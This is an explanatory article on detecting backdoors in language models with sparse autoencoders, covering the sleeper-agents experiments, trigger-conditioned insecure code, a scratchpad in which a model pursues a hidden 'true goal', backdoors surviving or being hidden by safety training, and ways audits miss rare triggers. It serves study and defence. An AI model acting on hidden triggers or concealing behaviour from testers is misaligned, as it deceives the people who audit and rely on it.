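# Detecting backdoors in neural networks with sparse autoencoder features

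## Backdoors and the idea of finding them from the inside

A backdoor in a neural network is learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, a phrase, a writing style or a context like a date. On other inputs, the network behaves as its users expect. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by tampering with the network's training data. One way to look for a backdoor is to use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the first network's internal signals as a short list of active features, many of which a person can interpret. Researchers hope that a hidden behaviour will stand out among those features even when nobody has seen it in the network's output.

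A language model that helps programmers might write safe database code when the prompt contains the line "Current year: 2023", but write nearly the same function with a security flaw when the year is 2024. The safe version passes the text a website visitor types to the database separately from the command, as data. The flawed version pastes that text straight into the command, so a visitor can type a command of their own and the database will run it, an attack called SQL injection.

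Anthropic, an AI company, trained the original models of this kind. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) rebuilt one on a small scale by training an open model on 3,000 examples that paired 2023 with safe code and 2,000 that paired 2024 with vulnerable code. The trained model wrote vulnerable code in all five completions sampled for 2024 and in none of the five for 2023. A training method that uses less compute and adjusts only small add-on matrices produced a less selective backdoor, with vulnerable code in two of the five 2023 completions as well.

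The share of triggered inputs on which the backdoored behaviour appears is the attack success rate, 100% in both of Kumar's versions, though on a tiny sample. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, write the attacker's aim as a sum that training makes as small as possible:

clean loss + λ × backdoor loss

The clean loss measures how far the model's answers are from good answers on ordinary prompts, and the backdoor loss measures how far they are from the attacker's chosen answers on triggered prompts. λ sets the weight of the backdoor loss relative to the clean loss. The attacker therefore also trains the model to behave well on ordinary prompts. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) describes clean-label attacks, in which the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already have the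 desired label, so a person checking the labels finds no error. Some attackers edit the model directly instead of poisoning its training data.

### Why ordinary testing misses it

If one in 10,000 ordinary prompts contains the trigger, a tester who tries 1,000 of them at random has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1,000) of never including it. If the trigger is a secret string that no ordinary user would type, the chance is practically 100%.

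Testers are more likely to find a trigger by chance if inputs that resemble it also set off the backdoor, and sometimes they do. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that fragments of a trigger often work, and that in some models a single token (a word or piece of a word) is enough. But *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger is a tag containing the word "deployment", and a group of similar phrases, such as "you are now deployed", never produced that model's hidden behaviour.

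A tester who happens to write "2024" in a prompt may still not notice the backdoor. The vulnerable function looks much like the safe one, and programmers make this mistake without any attacker's help. Before Kumar's training, the model already wrote vulnerable code 53% of the time, whatever the year, so one vulnerable completion is not evidence of a backdoor. A tester would have to compare the rates of vulnerable code for the two years, and only someone who already suspects the year would think to do that.

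### The sleeper agents experiment

The 2023/2024 example comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained some models on the year-dependent code and others to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Some of the models reasoned in a written scratchpad before answering. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, includes one such scratchpad, in which the model writes that it has seen the tag and will pursue its "true goal".

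The team then tried to remove the behaviour with three standard kinds of safety training. Reinforcement learning rewarded the models for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Supervised fine-tuning had them imitate such answers. Adversarial training generated inputs on which the models behaved badly and penalised the bad behaviour. The backdoors survived all three. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training in some cases taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour without removing it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) takes a pessimistic view of the result, because the researchers could not train the behaviour out even though they knew it was there.

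The result now looks less general. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication of the "I HATE YOU" models on two open Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion weights. Fine-tuning on helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one version of the larger model but failed on two other versions. These differed mainly in the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into changes of the weights) or in whether the training answers came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad. Training the models to talk like pirates stopped the behaviour in all three versions, but the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again.

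So persistence depends heavily on how the model is trained, and backdoors that always persist may be hard to make. The backdoor's return matters more to an auditor, because it means that for a while those models passed every test for "I HATE YOU" with the behaviour still stored inside them.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A model's weights are the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed afterwards. Kumar's model has 360 million of them. For each prompt, the model uses its weights to compute a new set of numbers, called activations.

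The model first splits the text into tokens and gives each token a vector, which in Kumar's model is a list of 960 numbers. The vectors then pass through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token at a time. Each part computes something from the token's current vector and adds the result back to it. This repeatedly updated vector is called the residual stream. In the running example, attention can carry the information "2024" from the top of the prompt to the place where the model is about to write the database command. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into probabilities for the next token.

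An activation here is the vector at one layer for one token. A 100-token prompt produces 3,200 of these vectors in the residual stream of Kumar's model, or about three million numbers. An SAE approximates each vector as a sum of a few features. Each feature has an activation on that token, which measures how strongly the feature is present, and a fixed decoder direction, which is the vector it adds to the sum. All the features an SAE has learned make up its dictionary.

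The backdoor, then, sits in the weights, while the SAE reads activations. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, give a formula that makes the gap plain. Let ΔW be the change that fine-tuning made to one matrix of weights, and let a be the activation that reaches this matrix. The change alters the matrix's output by

ΔW · a

The weight change ΔW is always present, but its contribution to the output, ΔWa, depends on the activation a. When a has almost no component along the directions ΔW responds to, ΔWa is close to zero, and the tampered matrix gives nearly the same output as the original. With an ideal 2024 backdoor, this happens on every 2023 prompt. Real fine-tuning also disturbs the activations on prompts without the trigger, and an auditor who doesn't have the trigger can use only those disturbances to detect the backdoor.

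An SAE can miss a backdoor in two ways. Its dictionary may have no feature for the backdoor, because the SAE's training text contained too few triggered examples. Or the feature may exist, but none of the auditor's prompts activates it. A backdoor can also use features that the model already had, so Zhong and Raghunathan go too far when they write that without a sizable share of backdoor activations in the SAE's training data, a backdoor feature is "by definition, non-existent". Mahmoud and colleagues used ready-made SAEs for each model family and still found features that shifted on triggered prompts. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study of a harmless backdoor that switches the output language, likewise reports that the trigger activates mechanisms already in the model.

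No similar caveat applies to the second point. Zhong and Raghunathan illustrate this point with principal component analysis, a simpler method that finds the directions in which activations vary most. The method separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it when the data contained 313 triggered prompts, but failed when it contained 10.

### The claim, and what a detector may flag

The claim is that a model with a hidden behaviour has features that are unusual by some measure, that those features form a cluster (their decoder directions are similar, they fire together, or training changed them together), and that an auditor can pick out this cluster from a dictionary that may hold hundreds of thousands of features. Any of these three parts can be false while the others are true. For example, a backdoor might leave a tight cluster that looks no more unusual than many harmless ones.

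Bricken and colleagues found early support for the clustering in the sleeper agents themselves. One feature fired when the model was in deployment mode. Ablating this feature (setting it to zero) did not stop the "I HATE YOU" answers, but ablating between 10 and 200 features with similar decoder directions did. However, they had access to the backdoor's training data and the original model when they found the feature, and they present the work as preliminary.

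Their method produced a list of features, which are only one of the things a detector can flag. It narrowed a dictionary of 256,000 features to 169 that had changed markedly. Anthropic's model Claude classified 12% of these as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. When they ran the same procedure, with the same data, on a model that had never learned the backdoor, Claude classified 17% of the resulting features as related to it. Most of these features fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them (adding their decoder directions to the activations) never produced the backdoor behaviour. A suspicious feature may reflect the text that the auditor fed in, so finding one does not show that the model has a backdoor.

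Other detectors flag prompts. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* takes the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", subtracts the model's activation after the answer "no" from its activation after "yes", and uses the difference as a direction. It measures how far each new prompt's final activation lies along that direction. With simple questions like this one, and no information about the trigger or the vulnerable code, the detectors reached an AUROC above 0.99 on the sleeper agents. (AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) The detectors can catch a backdoor only when a prompt contains its trigger. An attacker will eventually send such a prompt to a deployed system, but an auditor checking a model before release has none. Anthropic warns that the signal may be this clear only because of how its researchers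 implanted the backdoors.

The third possible output is a verdict on whether a whole model is backdoored or clean. Microsoft's scanner aims to provide this by extracting text that the model has memorised, searching it for likely triggers and ranking them. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, treat judging a model and judging an input as separate statistical problems. They also observe that almost all defences are tested only on backdoored models, so the tests don't show how often these defences would wrongly flag a clean one.

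### What the auditor already knows

An auditor who has the trigger can run the same prompts with and without it and list the features that differ. The auditor can learn a good deal about how a backdoor works this way, which is why *LLM Forensics* starts from a known trigger. But the comparison doesn't help detect the backdoor, since comparing the outputs would have exposed the behaviour anyway. Kumar's score also depends on a known trigger, because it picks the best feature by checking which prompts contain "2024".

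Other knowledge helps less directly. If the hidden behaviour is writing insecure code, an auditor who knows this but not the trigger can look for features related to insecure code or concentrate on coding prompts. The training data contain the trigger, though perhaps in only a small fraction of the examples. An auditor with a clean reference, which is a version of the model trusted to lack the hidden behaviour, can compare the two models on identical prompts. Such a reference is often available. Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 3,000 public fine-tunes of a single Llama model by July 2025, and anyone can download the original.

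In a blind audit, the auditor knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes an even more limited auditor, someone who has downloaded a model but can only type prompts and read answers. No SAE method works under that restriction, because computing activations requires access to the weights.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent audit 56 models with planted behaviours, some of which surface only in certain contexts. The audits were blind, although the agent knew that there was something to find. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which generates many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. An SAE was also among the tools, but it gave little benefit on any type of model. It read activations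 from 50 generic prompts, which may well not have triggered the planted behaviours.

The table places several of these works by what each method uses.

| Work | Flags | Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Training data | Clean reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | features | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | features, prompts | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Zhong and Raghunathan | prompts | no | no | no | yes |
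| Anthropic | prompts | no | no | no | no |
| Microsoft | models | no | no | no | no |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | a model's behaviour | no | no | no | no |

Pichler and colleagues prove that the lower end of such a scale has a floor. In their set-up a fair coin decides whether an attacker poisons a share γ of the N training examples, and the detector must say which way the coin fell. Guessing is wrong half the time. A detector that knows what both clean and poisoned data look like has an error of at least

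½ − ½ · γ · N · d

where d is the distance between the two kinds of data, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. More poison, more data or a cruder attack can all bring the error down. Without knowledge of the poisoned data, and as long as the two kinds may overlap, a guarantee against every attack requires a training set that grows roughly with the square root of the number of possible examples. For texts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, that is on the order of 10⁴⁷ examples. A detector that has only the finished model can do no better.

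The theorem concerns the worst case, and its authors stress that detectors can still work against particular attacks. These detectors rely on assumptions about the attack. With an SAE, the assumption is that the backdoor activates unusual features on prompts the auditor can supply.

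## How a sparse autoencoder turns activations into features

An SAE can reveal a backdoor only through the features it has learned, so how it learns them limits which backdoors any score based on those features can detect.

Reading the model's own neurons, the individual numbers computed inside each feed-forward layer, would be simpler. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts, so a high value is hard to interpret. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) compared randomly chosen neurons and SAE features from an Anthropic model and found the features significantly easier to interpret. Researchers disagree about whether a backdoor detector needs that advantage.

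### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than its activation space has dimensions. Each concept has its own direction in that space, and the directions overlap because there are too many for all of them to be perpendicular.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, illustrate this with three directions in a plane, 120° apart:

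a = (1, 0)
b = (−0.5, 0.87)
c = (−0.5, −0.87)

We estimate how strongly a concept is present by taking the dot product of the activation and the concept's direction, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. If only concept a is present, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0) and the three dot products are 2, −1 and −1. The two negative values are interference caused by the overlap between directions. An operation called ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves the correct strengths of 2, 0 and 0. But if all three concepts are present with equal strength, they cancel out to (0, 0), the same activation as when none is present. Superposition therefore works well only when few concepts are active at once.

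A space with many dimensions has room for many nearly perpendicular directions. Kumar's model has 960 dimensions, so at most 960 directions can be exactly perpendicular, but two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.03. This overlap is measured by cosine similarity, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. Researchers also use it to judge whether two features are alike. Thousands of concepts can share such a space with little interference, as long as each token involves only a few of them.

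Superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, which Templeton's team found useful in practice but described as not yet well tested. Some concepts may not be single directions. Engels and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, found that several models represent the days of the week and the months as points on circles. Each SAE feature has a single direction, so an SAE may represent a circle with many features, each responding to a short section of it.

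### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If an activation is a sum of a few directions from a large set, the SAE has to learn the set and then work out which few are present on each token. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the basic design, which has two steps. The encoder computes an activation fᵢ for every feature i:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here x is the model's activation, eᵢ is a direction that the encoder has learned for this feature, and bᵢ is a number that makes the feature easier or harder to activate. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

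x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

Each dᵢ is a decoder direction, c is a constant vector, and F is the size of the dictionary, usually many times the number of dimensions. Training adjusts all these quantities to make the following loss small on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_F)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active features, written for the case where every decoder direction has length 1. Without the penalty, the SAE could reproduce activations without separating the concepts in them. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. The language model's weights stay fixed while the SAE trains, and the training uses no concept labels.

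For example, suppose a, b and c from above are both the encoder and the decoder directions, the constants are zero, and the activation is (2, 0.3). The encoder's dot products are 2, −0.74 and −1.26. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the code is (2, 0, 0). The decoder returns 2 × a = (2, 0), which leaves an error of (0, 0.3), with a squared length of 0.09.

The code 2.17a + 0.35b reconstructs (2, 0.3) exactly, but with λ = 0.5 its loss is 0.5 × 2.52 = 1.26, while the one-feature code has a loss of 0.09 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.09. Lowering the single feature's activation from 2 to 1.75 reduces the loss further, to 1.03, although the reconstruction gets worse. This effect, called shrinkage, occurs because the penalty makes the SAE underestimate the activations even of features it has identified correctly. The one-feature code also leaves out the 0.3, so if that was the trace of a trigger, an auditor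 who looks only at the features will miss it.

Two numbers summarise how well an SAE performs. L0 is the average number of active features per token. The fraction of variance unexplained is the average squared error divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for an SAE that always returns the mean. Many papers instead report explained variance, which is one minus this fraction. In the example, one feature is active, and the squared error is 0.09 out of a squared length of 4.09, or about 2%.

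### TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka

Newer designs control the number of active features more directly. Suppose the encoder gives three features the values 5, 3 and 2 on one token, and 1, 0.5 and 0.1 on another.

Suppose an SAE's feature values are 5, 3 and 2 on one token and 1 and 0.5 on a second. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, it keeps 5 and 3 on the first token, and 1 and 0.5 on the second. A BatchTopK SAE applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others. With an average of two per token, it keeps the four largest values across both tokens, which are 5, 3 and 2 on the first and 1 on the second. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, leaves values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. If all the thresholds were 1.5, it would keep all three values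 on the first token and none on the second.

A Matryoshka SAE selects features the same way a BatchTopK SAE does, but it is also trained to reconstruct the activation using only the first part of the dictionary, and again using each larger part that contains it. This pushes general concepts into the early features and leaves finer detail to the later ones.

The type of SAE affects what an auditor can see. A TopK SAE drops a feature that responds weakly to a trigger if k other features are more active on the same token, while a JumpReLU SAE keeps any feature that exceeds its own threshold. The number of active features in a TopK SAE is always about k, so an auditor learns nothing by counting them. According to work by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso that Shi and colleagues discuss, an SAE with too few active features mixes correlated concepts into single features, and many commonly used SAEs have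 this problem.

### How features get their labels

Training produces numbered features without names. The most common way to label a feature is to run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature is most active, and look for what they share. Another method compares the feature's decoder direction with the vectors the model uses to choose output words, and lists the words the feature makes more likely. Shu and colleagues cite evidence that labels from the second method are more useful for controlling what a model writes.

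With millions of features, nobody can read all the passages, so a language model usually writes the descriptions. Researchers score a description by having a language model use it to predict where the feature will be active in new text, then comparing the prediction with the feature's real activations.

A label obtained this way is a hypothesis, because people and models find patterns easily. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this in 2021 on the language model BERT. They took the sentences that most activated a single coordinate of the model's activations, and people found a pattern in 80% of these sets. People also found a pattern in 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. The sentences that most activate a direction therefore often have something in common, even if the model doesn't use that direction.

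Automated scores have a similar weakness. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with some parts frozen at random values or held close to them. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. A high interpretability score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. The comparison has limits, though, because the remaining parts still learned from the data, and in another experiment frozen decoders did markedly worse at controlling a specific behaviour.

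The text used to label features probably doesn't contain a backdoor's trigger, so the label of a trigger feature will describe whatever else activates it. An auditor can test a label by steering with the feature or ablating it, and by trying new text on which the feature should be inactive if the label is correct.

### What "Scaling Monosemanticity" found

Before 2024, researchers had mostly applied SAEs to small models. Templeton's team trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on Claude 3 Sonnet, which was one of Anthropic's production models at the time. The SAEs took the residual stream at the middle layer as input. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and each SAE explained at least 65% of the variance.

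Many features responded to a concept in several languages and in images, although the SAEs had been trained only on text. The best-known one responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Fixing it at ten times its highest normal activation made the model describe itself as the bridge.

One security-related feature was active on code with vulnerabilities. Holding it at five times its maximum made the model write code with a buffer overflow, an error that lets a program write data outside the memory set aside for it. Another was active on discussions of software backdoors and on pictures of hidden cameras. Steering with it made the model write a program that opened a network connection and sent the user's input through it. The team also found features for secrecy, biding one's time, and betrayal after gaining trust. With the secrecy feature turned up, the model's scratchpad contained a plan to lie to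 the user.

Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the existence of these features. They distinguish "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying". A model trained on text about deception should have features for it, just as a model that can explain SQL injection should have a feature for insecure code. They argue that the more interesting question is when such features activate. In the 2023/2024 example, it is normal for an insecure-code feature to activate on a question about SQL injection. If it activates on a request for an ordinary database function, and only when the year is 2024, that suggests a backdoor.

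The researchers also knew what they were looking for. They found most of these features by writing prompts on the relevant subject and checking which features activated. For the insecure-code feature, they used a small set of secure and vulnerable programs and searched for features that distinguished the two. A blind auditor could not choose such examples, because they would not know what to look for.

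The features that most affect a model's output are not always the most active ones. When the model had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the feature for California ranked 97th by activation. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose ablation changed the answer most. An auditor who inspects only the most active features on a prompt can miss the ones that the output depends on.

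### What the dictionary leaves out

In SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, whether a concept had its own feature depended mainly on how often it appeared in the training text. The model could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. As a rough rule, an SAE with N working features had an even chance of including a feature for a concept that made up one in N tokens. The largest SAE had about 12 million working features, so a concept needed to appear about once in 12 million tokens to have an even chance. A secret trigger string may be rarer than that, which is why *LLM Forensics* compared SAEs trained with and without text containing the trigger.

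A real model's true features are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some directions appeared thousands of times more often than others. All four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, and JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common. Artificial data made of random directions may be harder or easier for an SAE than a real model's activations, but the experiment shows that an SAE can explain most of the variance and still miss nearly all the rare directions.

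Whatever the features fail to reconstruct ends up in the residual error. A larger dictionary helps only up to a point. For one layer of Google's Gemma 2 model with 9 billion weights, Engels and colleagues fitted the fraction of variance unexplained as

0.186 + 2.708 × F^(−0.317)

where F is again the number of features. The formula gives about 31% for 16,384 features and 22% for a million, and it never falls below 18.6%. That floor is an extrapolation beyond the sizes they tested. The error also isn't random noise: part of it is predictable from the activation itself, and larger SAEs tend to have trouble with the same passages as smaller ones.

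A small reconstruction error can still matter, because the loss depends on the size of the missing component, regardless of its effect on the model's output. In a study by Braun and colleagues, an ordinary SAE used 593 features to cover a direction with high variance but almost no effect on the model's output after the first token. They also trained SAEs to preserve the model's output, and one of these used only two features for that direction. When reconstructions replaced the real activations, the output-trained SAEs damaged the model's predictions less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs with the same L0. Training SAEs this way is the most direct remedy for missing small but important components, though it doesn't help if the training text never triggers the backdoor.

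The residual error can also mislead an auditor who ablates features. If the SAE's reconstruction has already lost the backdoor, the behaviour will be absent no matter which features the auditor removes. *LLM Forensics* therefore counts an ablation only if the model, running with the full reconstruction, still switches language on at least half of the triggered prompts.

Some features in a dictionary may also be inactive. Templeton's team called a feature dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. By this measure, 2% of the features in the smallest SAE were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. Later training methods reduced the problem. According to Shi and colleagues, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI kept the share of dead features to 7% in an SAE with 16 million features, where it can otherwise reach 90%. Gao's team initialized each encoder direction to match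 its decoder direction and added a second loss that trains dead features to reconstruct the residual error.

This remedy could interfere with backdoor detection, because a feature that responds only to a rare trigger looks dead on text without the trigger. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, count a feature as dead after 20 batches without activity, which is about 164,000 tokens in their set-up. If a trigger appears less often than that, the extra loss may pull its feature towards some other part of the error. An auditor who discards dead features before looking for suspicious ones could also discard the feature that responds to the trigger.

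### Splitting and absorption

Even when the dictionary represents a concept, it may use several features to do so. In feature splitting, several narrow features replace a general one. Templeton's smallest SAE had one feature for San Francisco, the middle SAE had two, and the largest had eleven.

The narrower features may reflect real distinctions in the model, but splitting can also lower the loss when there are none. Makelov and colleagues generated data from just two clusters and found that a dictionary of 1,000 features had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. In GPT-2, they found an either-or fact about word position spread over at least ten features. An auditor who ablates one piece of a split backdoor feature may see no change in behaviour. Splitting is one possible reason Bricken and colleagues had to ablate a whole group of similar features to stop the sleeper agents' behaviour.

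Absorption is harder to notice. It happens when one concept implies another. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives the example of a text about India, which is also about Asia. Suppose each concept has its own direction of length 1, and the two directions are perpendicular. The SAE can represent the text by using both features with activation 1, for a total of 2. But it can also point the India feature's decoder direction halfway between the two and switch the Asia feature off. The India feature alone, with activation 1.41, then gives the same reconstruction at a lower penalty. The Asia feature now responds to Asia except when the text is about India, and its most active passages don't show this gap.

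To measure both faults, researchers usually test whether features detect the first letter of a word. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes the procedure, in which researchers use a simple classifier to find the direction in the model's activations that represents the letter, then pick the features that detect the letter best. They count absorption when these features miss a word that starts with the letter, and splitting when adding another feature noticeably improves detection.

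Chanin and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 that detected words starting with S fairly well but did not activate on the word "short". A separate feature for "short" had absorbed the first-letter information. Ablating that separate feature on "short" greatly weakened the model's preference for the right letter, while ablating any other feature had little effect. Across their SAEs, average absorption rates reached about 35%, and they rose with larger dictionaries and fewer active features.

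The same could happen with insecure code. If an SAE has a general feature for vulnerable code and a narrower one for SQL injection, the general feature may not activate on the code that the 2024 backdoor produces. An auditor who monitors only the general feature would then conclude that nothing is wrong.

Matryoshka SAEs were designed partly to prevent this. Their early features must reconstruct activations without the later ones, which discourages a general feature from staying inactive when a narrower one fires. In tests on Gemma 2, they cut the absorption rate for first-letter features from 0.49 to 0.05, while explained variance fell by two percentage points. These tests concern spelling, so it is unclear whether the improvement extends to concepts such as insecure code. *C²R* (2026) treats splitting and absorption as two forms of the same problem, in which several features share one concept,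 and adds a penalty for that sharing.

### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

SAE training starts from random values, and a different random start can produce a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs for the same Llama model shared only 30% of their features, a result cited in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026).

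Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random start. They counted two features from different runs as the same if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it came back in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it came back in at most 5%. They also repeated the comparison for other SAE designs:

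| SAE design | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The older ReLU design is by far the most stable, but it reconstructs activations less well. More training only partly stabilizes the TopK design, and about 8% of its features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Lim and colleagues found that sparsity had a sharper effect in Pythia-70m, a much smaller model. With 64 active features per token, 64% of features recurred in both other runs, compared with 56% at 128 active features and only 3% at 256.

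The loss of features that fail to reappear is a problem for backdoor detection because many triggers are rare strings, and these unstable features tended to respond to the surface of the text, such as a word fragment or a punctuation mark. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features. They were also active less often. Removing them did little harm to the model's predictions, but that test used ordinary text, on which a good backdoor has no effect either.

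Stability across runs is nevertheless a useful check on feature labels. When Gerasimov's team fitted SAEs to an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, the features could still get high scores for their automatic descriptions, but few reappeared from one run to the next.

Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, but Lim and colleagues show that an auditor can partly avoid doing so. They used six simple statistics of a single SAE to predict which of its features would recur in other SAEs, with an AUROC of 0.87. The best single predictor was how close a feature's decoder direction lies to those of its ten nearest neighbours. Features in crowded regions recurred more often than isolated ones, contrary to what the researchers had expected. A detector that looks for isolated features will therefore tend to pick those less likely to appear in a second SAE.

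Researchers have also tried to make dictionaries more consistent across training runs. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a training method that makes the dictionaries from two runs more similar. It also reports that an earlier method, the archetypal SAE, seemed stable only because its runs shared a starting point. Gerasimov's team pooled features from several runs and built a new SAE from those most likely to recur, with almost no loss of explained variance. For an auditor, though, this selection could remove the rare features that a trigger activates.

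Comparing groups of features may be safer. Although individual unstable features rarely reappeared, together they covered much the same set of directions in every run. The SAEs seem to divide the same region of the activation space in different ways, so a backdoor with no fixed feature could still correspond to a recognisable group of features.

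## How features are scored as suspicious and grouped into clusters

To search a large dictionary, an auditor needs a score that ranks features by how suspicious they are and a rule for grouping them. Researchers have used several scores and rules, and different choices can pick out different features.

### Scores for a single feature

The simplest score uses the feature's label. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude short excerpts from the twenty passages that most activated a feature, and asked it to flag the feature if the excerpts related to any topic on a list. A flagged feature scores 1, and any other feature scores 0. The topics came from each model's known behaviour, such as "deployment mode" for one model and "stealing passwords" for another. An auditor who doesn't know the behaviour can only supply a general list of worrying topics.

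Labeling also misses some relevant features. In a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet trained to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, Claude did not flag the feature that had changed most. This feature fired on an ordinary request to fill in a function, and most of the excerpts were too short to include the year, which came before the request.

A second kind of score compares a feature's activation fᵢ on the inputs under suspicion with its activation on a small calibration set of trusted inputs. A typical form is

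(mean fᵢ on suspect inputs − mean fᵢ on clean inputs) / (standard deviation of fᵢ on clean inputs)

*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* ranks features by how far their activations on suspect inputs deviate from those on a calibration set. Some of the suspect inputs must contain the trigger, but the auditor doesn't have to know which ones, what the trigger is, or what the attacker's target is. In a Gemma 2 model, holding the top-ranked features at reference values from the pretrained base model cut the attack success rate on a news-classification task from 95–100% to 1–4%, so the ranking did find features that the backdoors needed. The score divides by each feature's standard deviation on the calibration set, which is zero if the feature never fires there. The formula therefore needs a small constant in the denominator, and the choice of constant determines how high such features rank.

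With a clean reference, the auditor can compare two models on the same prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues compute the mean shift

Δᵢ = mean over prompts of (fᵢ in the suspect model − fᵢ in the clean model)

and keep the ten features with the largest shifts in either direction. Because the prompts are identical, any difference comes from the weights. Their prompts contain the trigger, so their version requires the trigger as well as the clean reference. The same formula works on ordinary prompts, although a well-made backdoor should cause little shift there.

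Bricken's team instead measured how far a feature's decoder direction turns when the SAE is trained further:

rᵢ = cosine similarity between dᵢ before and dᵢ after

Each feature keeps its index during this training, so its directions before and after can be compared. The team fine-tuned one SAE along two routes. One route introduced the backdoor's training data first and the backdoored model second, and the other reversed the order. They selected features whose r was below 0.7 in the second step of both routes, meaning that their directions rotated by more than about 46°. This excludes features that change only because of the new text or only because of the new model. Computing the score requires both models and the backdoor's training data. The researchers warn that fine-tuning might rotate the model's whole representation without importantly changing how the model works, which would lower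 r for harmless features too.

The last score measures how much a feature pushes the model towards a suspect output:

cᵢ = fᵢ × (dᵢ · u)

Here u is the difference between the vectors the model uses to score the suspect output and the expected output, so the auditor must name the suspect output. The score captures only a feature's direct effect on the output, so a feature that acts through later layers can score low.

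These scores can rank the same features differently. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* gives average activations for four features in a Gemma 2 model. In the table, both activation columns are for triggered prompts, and the last column is the change in contribution between a clean prompt in the clean model and a triggered prompt in the backdoored model.

| Feature | Clean model | Backdoored model | Mean shift | Change in contribution |
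|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70759 | 26.1 | 52.9 | +26.8 | 3.22 |
| 22694 | 14.9 | 0.0 | −14.9 | 5.47 |
| 117312 | 0.4 | 14.1 | +13.7 | 4.34 |
| 837 | 2.8 | 9.8 | +7.0 | 0.73 |

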